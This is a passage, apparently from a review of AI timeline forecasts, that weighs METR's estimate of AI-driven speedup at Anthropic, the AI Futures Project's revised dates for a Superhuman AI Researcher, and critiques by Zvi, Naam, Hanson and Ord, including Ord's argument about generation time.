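METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts far more than any of these revisions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which follows if the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

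All the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They reached their dates in several ways. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
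| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that show a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they depend heavily on data from Anthropic and several start from METR's estimate. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just made a bad prediction. If fewer than 4% of its runs reach the observed speedup, keeping only those runs means relying on unusual combinations of settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

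The forecast depends heavily on where in METR's range the true figure lies. At the low end, where Anthropic's pace is only 1.3 times its old pace, the speedup from AI would be about 1.23. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, so a result at the low end would have confirmed his view instead of overturning it.

In April, Greenblatt wrote that if he became convinced that labour uplift at Anthropic was fourfold, his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

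### Objections to the forecasts

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi accepts METR's finding and agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he doesn't accept the new dates. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and points out that small changes in the rate of an accelerating process make a large difference to when it reaches a given level.

Others doubt the evidence. Anthropic redacted key evidence behind METR's judgement, and a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report "is missing too much". Naam objects that METR's time horizons overstate what AI can do in real research. His objection is strongest against the December and April forecasts, which relied on those horizons. The August version relies mainly on coding uplift, which should already reflect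 the failures he describes if staff estimate it honestly.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that Anthropic's faster pace could be a single jump or a product of the benchmarks. He also doubts that rapid gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to most other jobs. This second doubt weakens the forecast for all white-collar work more than the one for AI research, which consists largely of coding and experiments that a computer can score.

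The strongest criticism of the models themselves is that most of them treat AI as improving continuously, so that every gain immediately speeds up the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that improvement comes in steps, because a lab has to find a better method, train a system with it and put that system to work. He calls the length of one cycle the generation time. In the usual equations, faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen, but it makes growth just before that date look extremely steep. Ord proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain from each cycle.

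For example, suppose each cycle doubles AI's ability, the first takes 24 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The cycles last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and ability becomes infinite after four years. If no cycle can take less than three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, ability is only 32 times its starting level after four years. From then on it doubles every three months.

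That is still a 16-fold gain every year, so Ord's argument doesn't rule out very rapid progress. It limits how abruptly AI could improve after it takes over research, and it has little bearing on whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. Labs might also shorten the cycle by improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

The AI Futures Project already made one correction of this kind in August, when Lifland and colleagues began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, because a better algorithm doesn't improve a model's abilities until the company trains a model with it. The change made the fastest takeoffs less likely.
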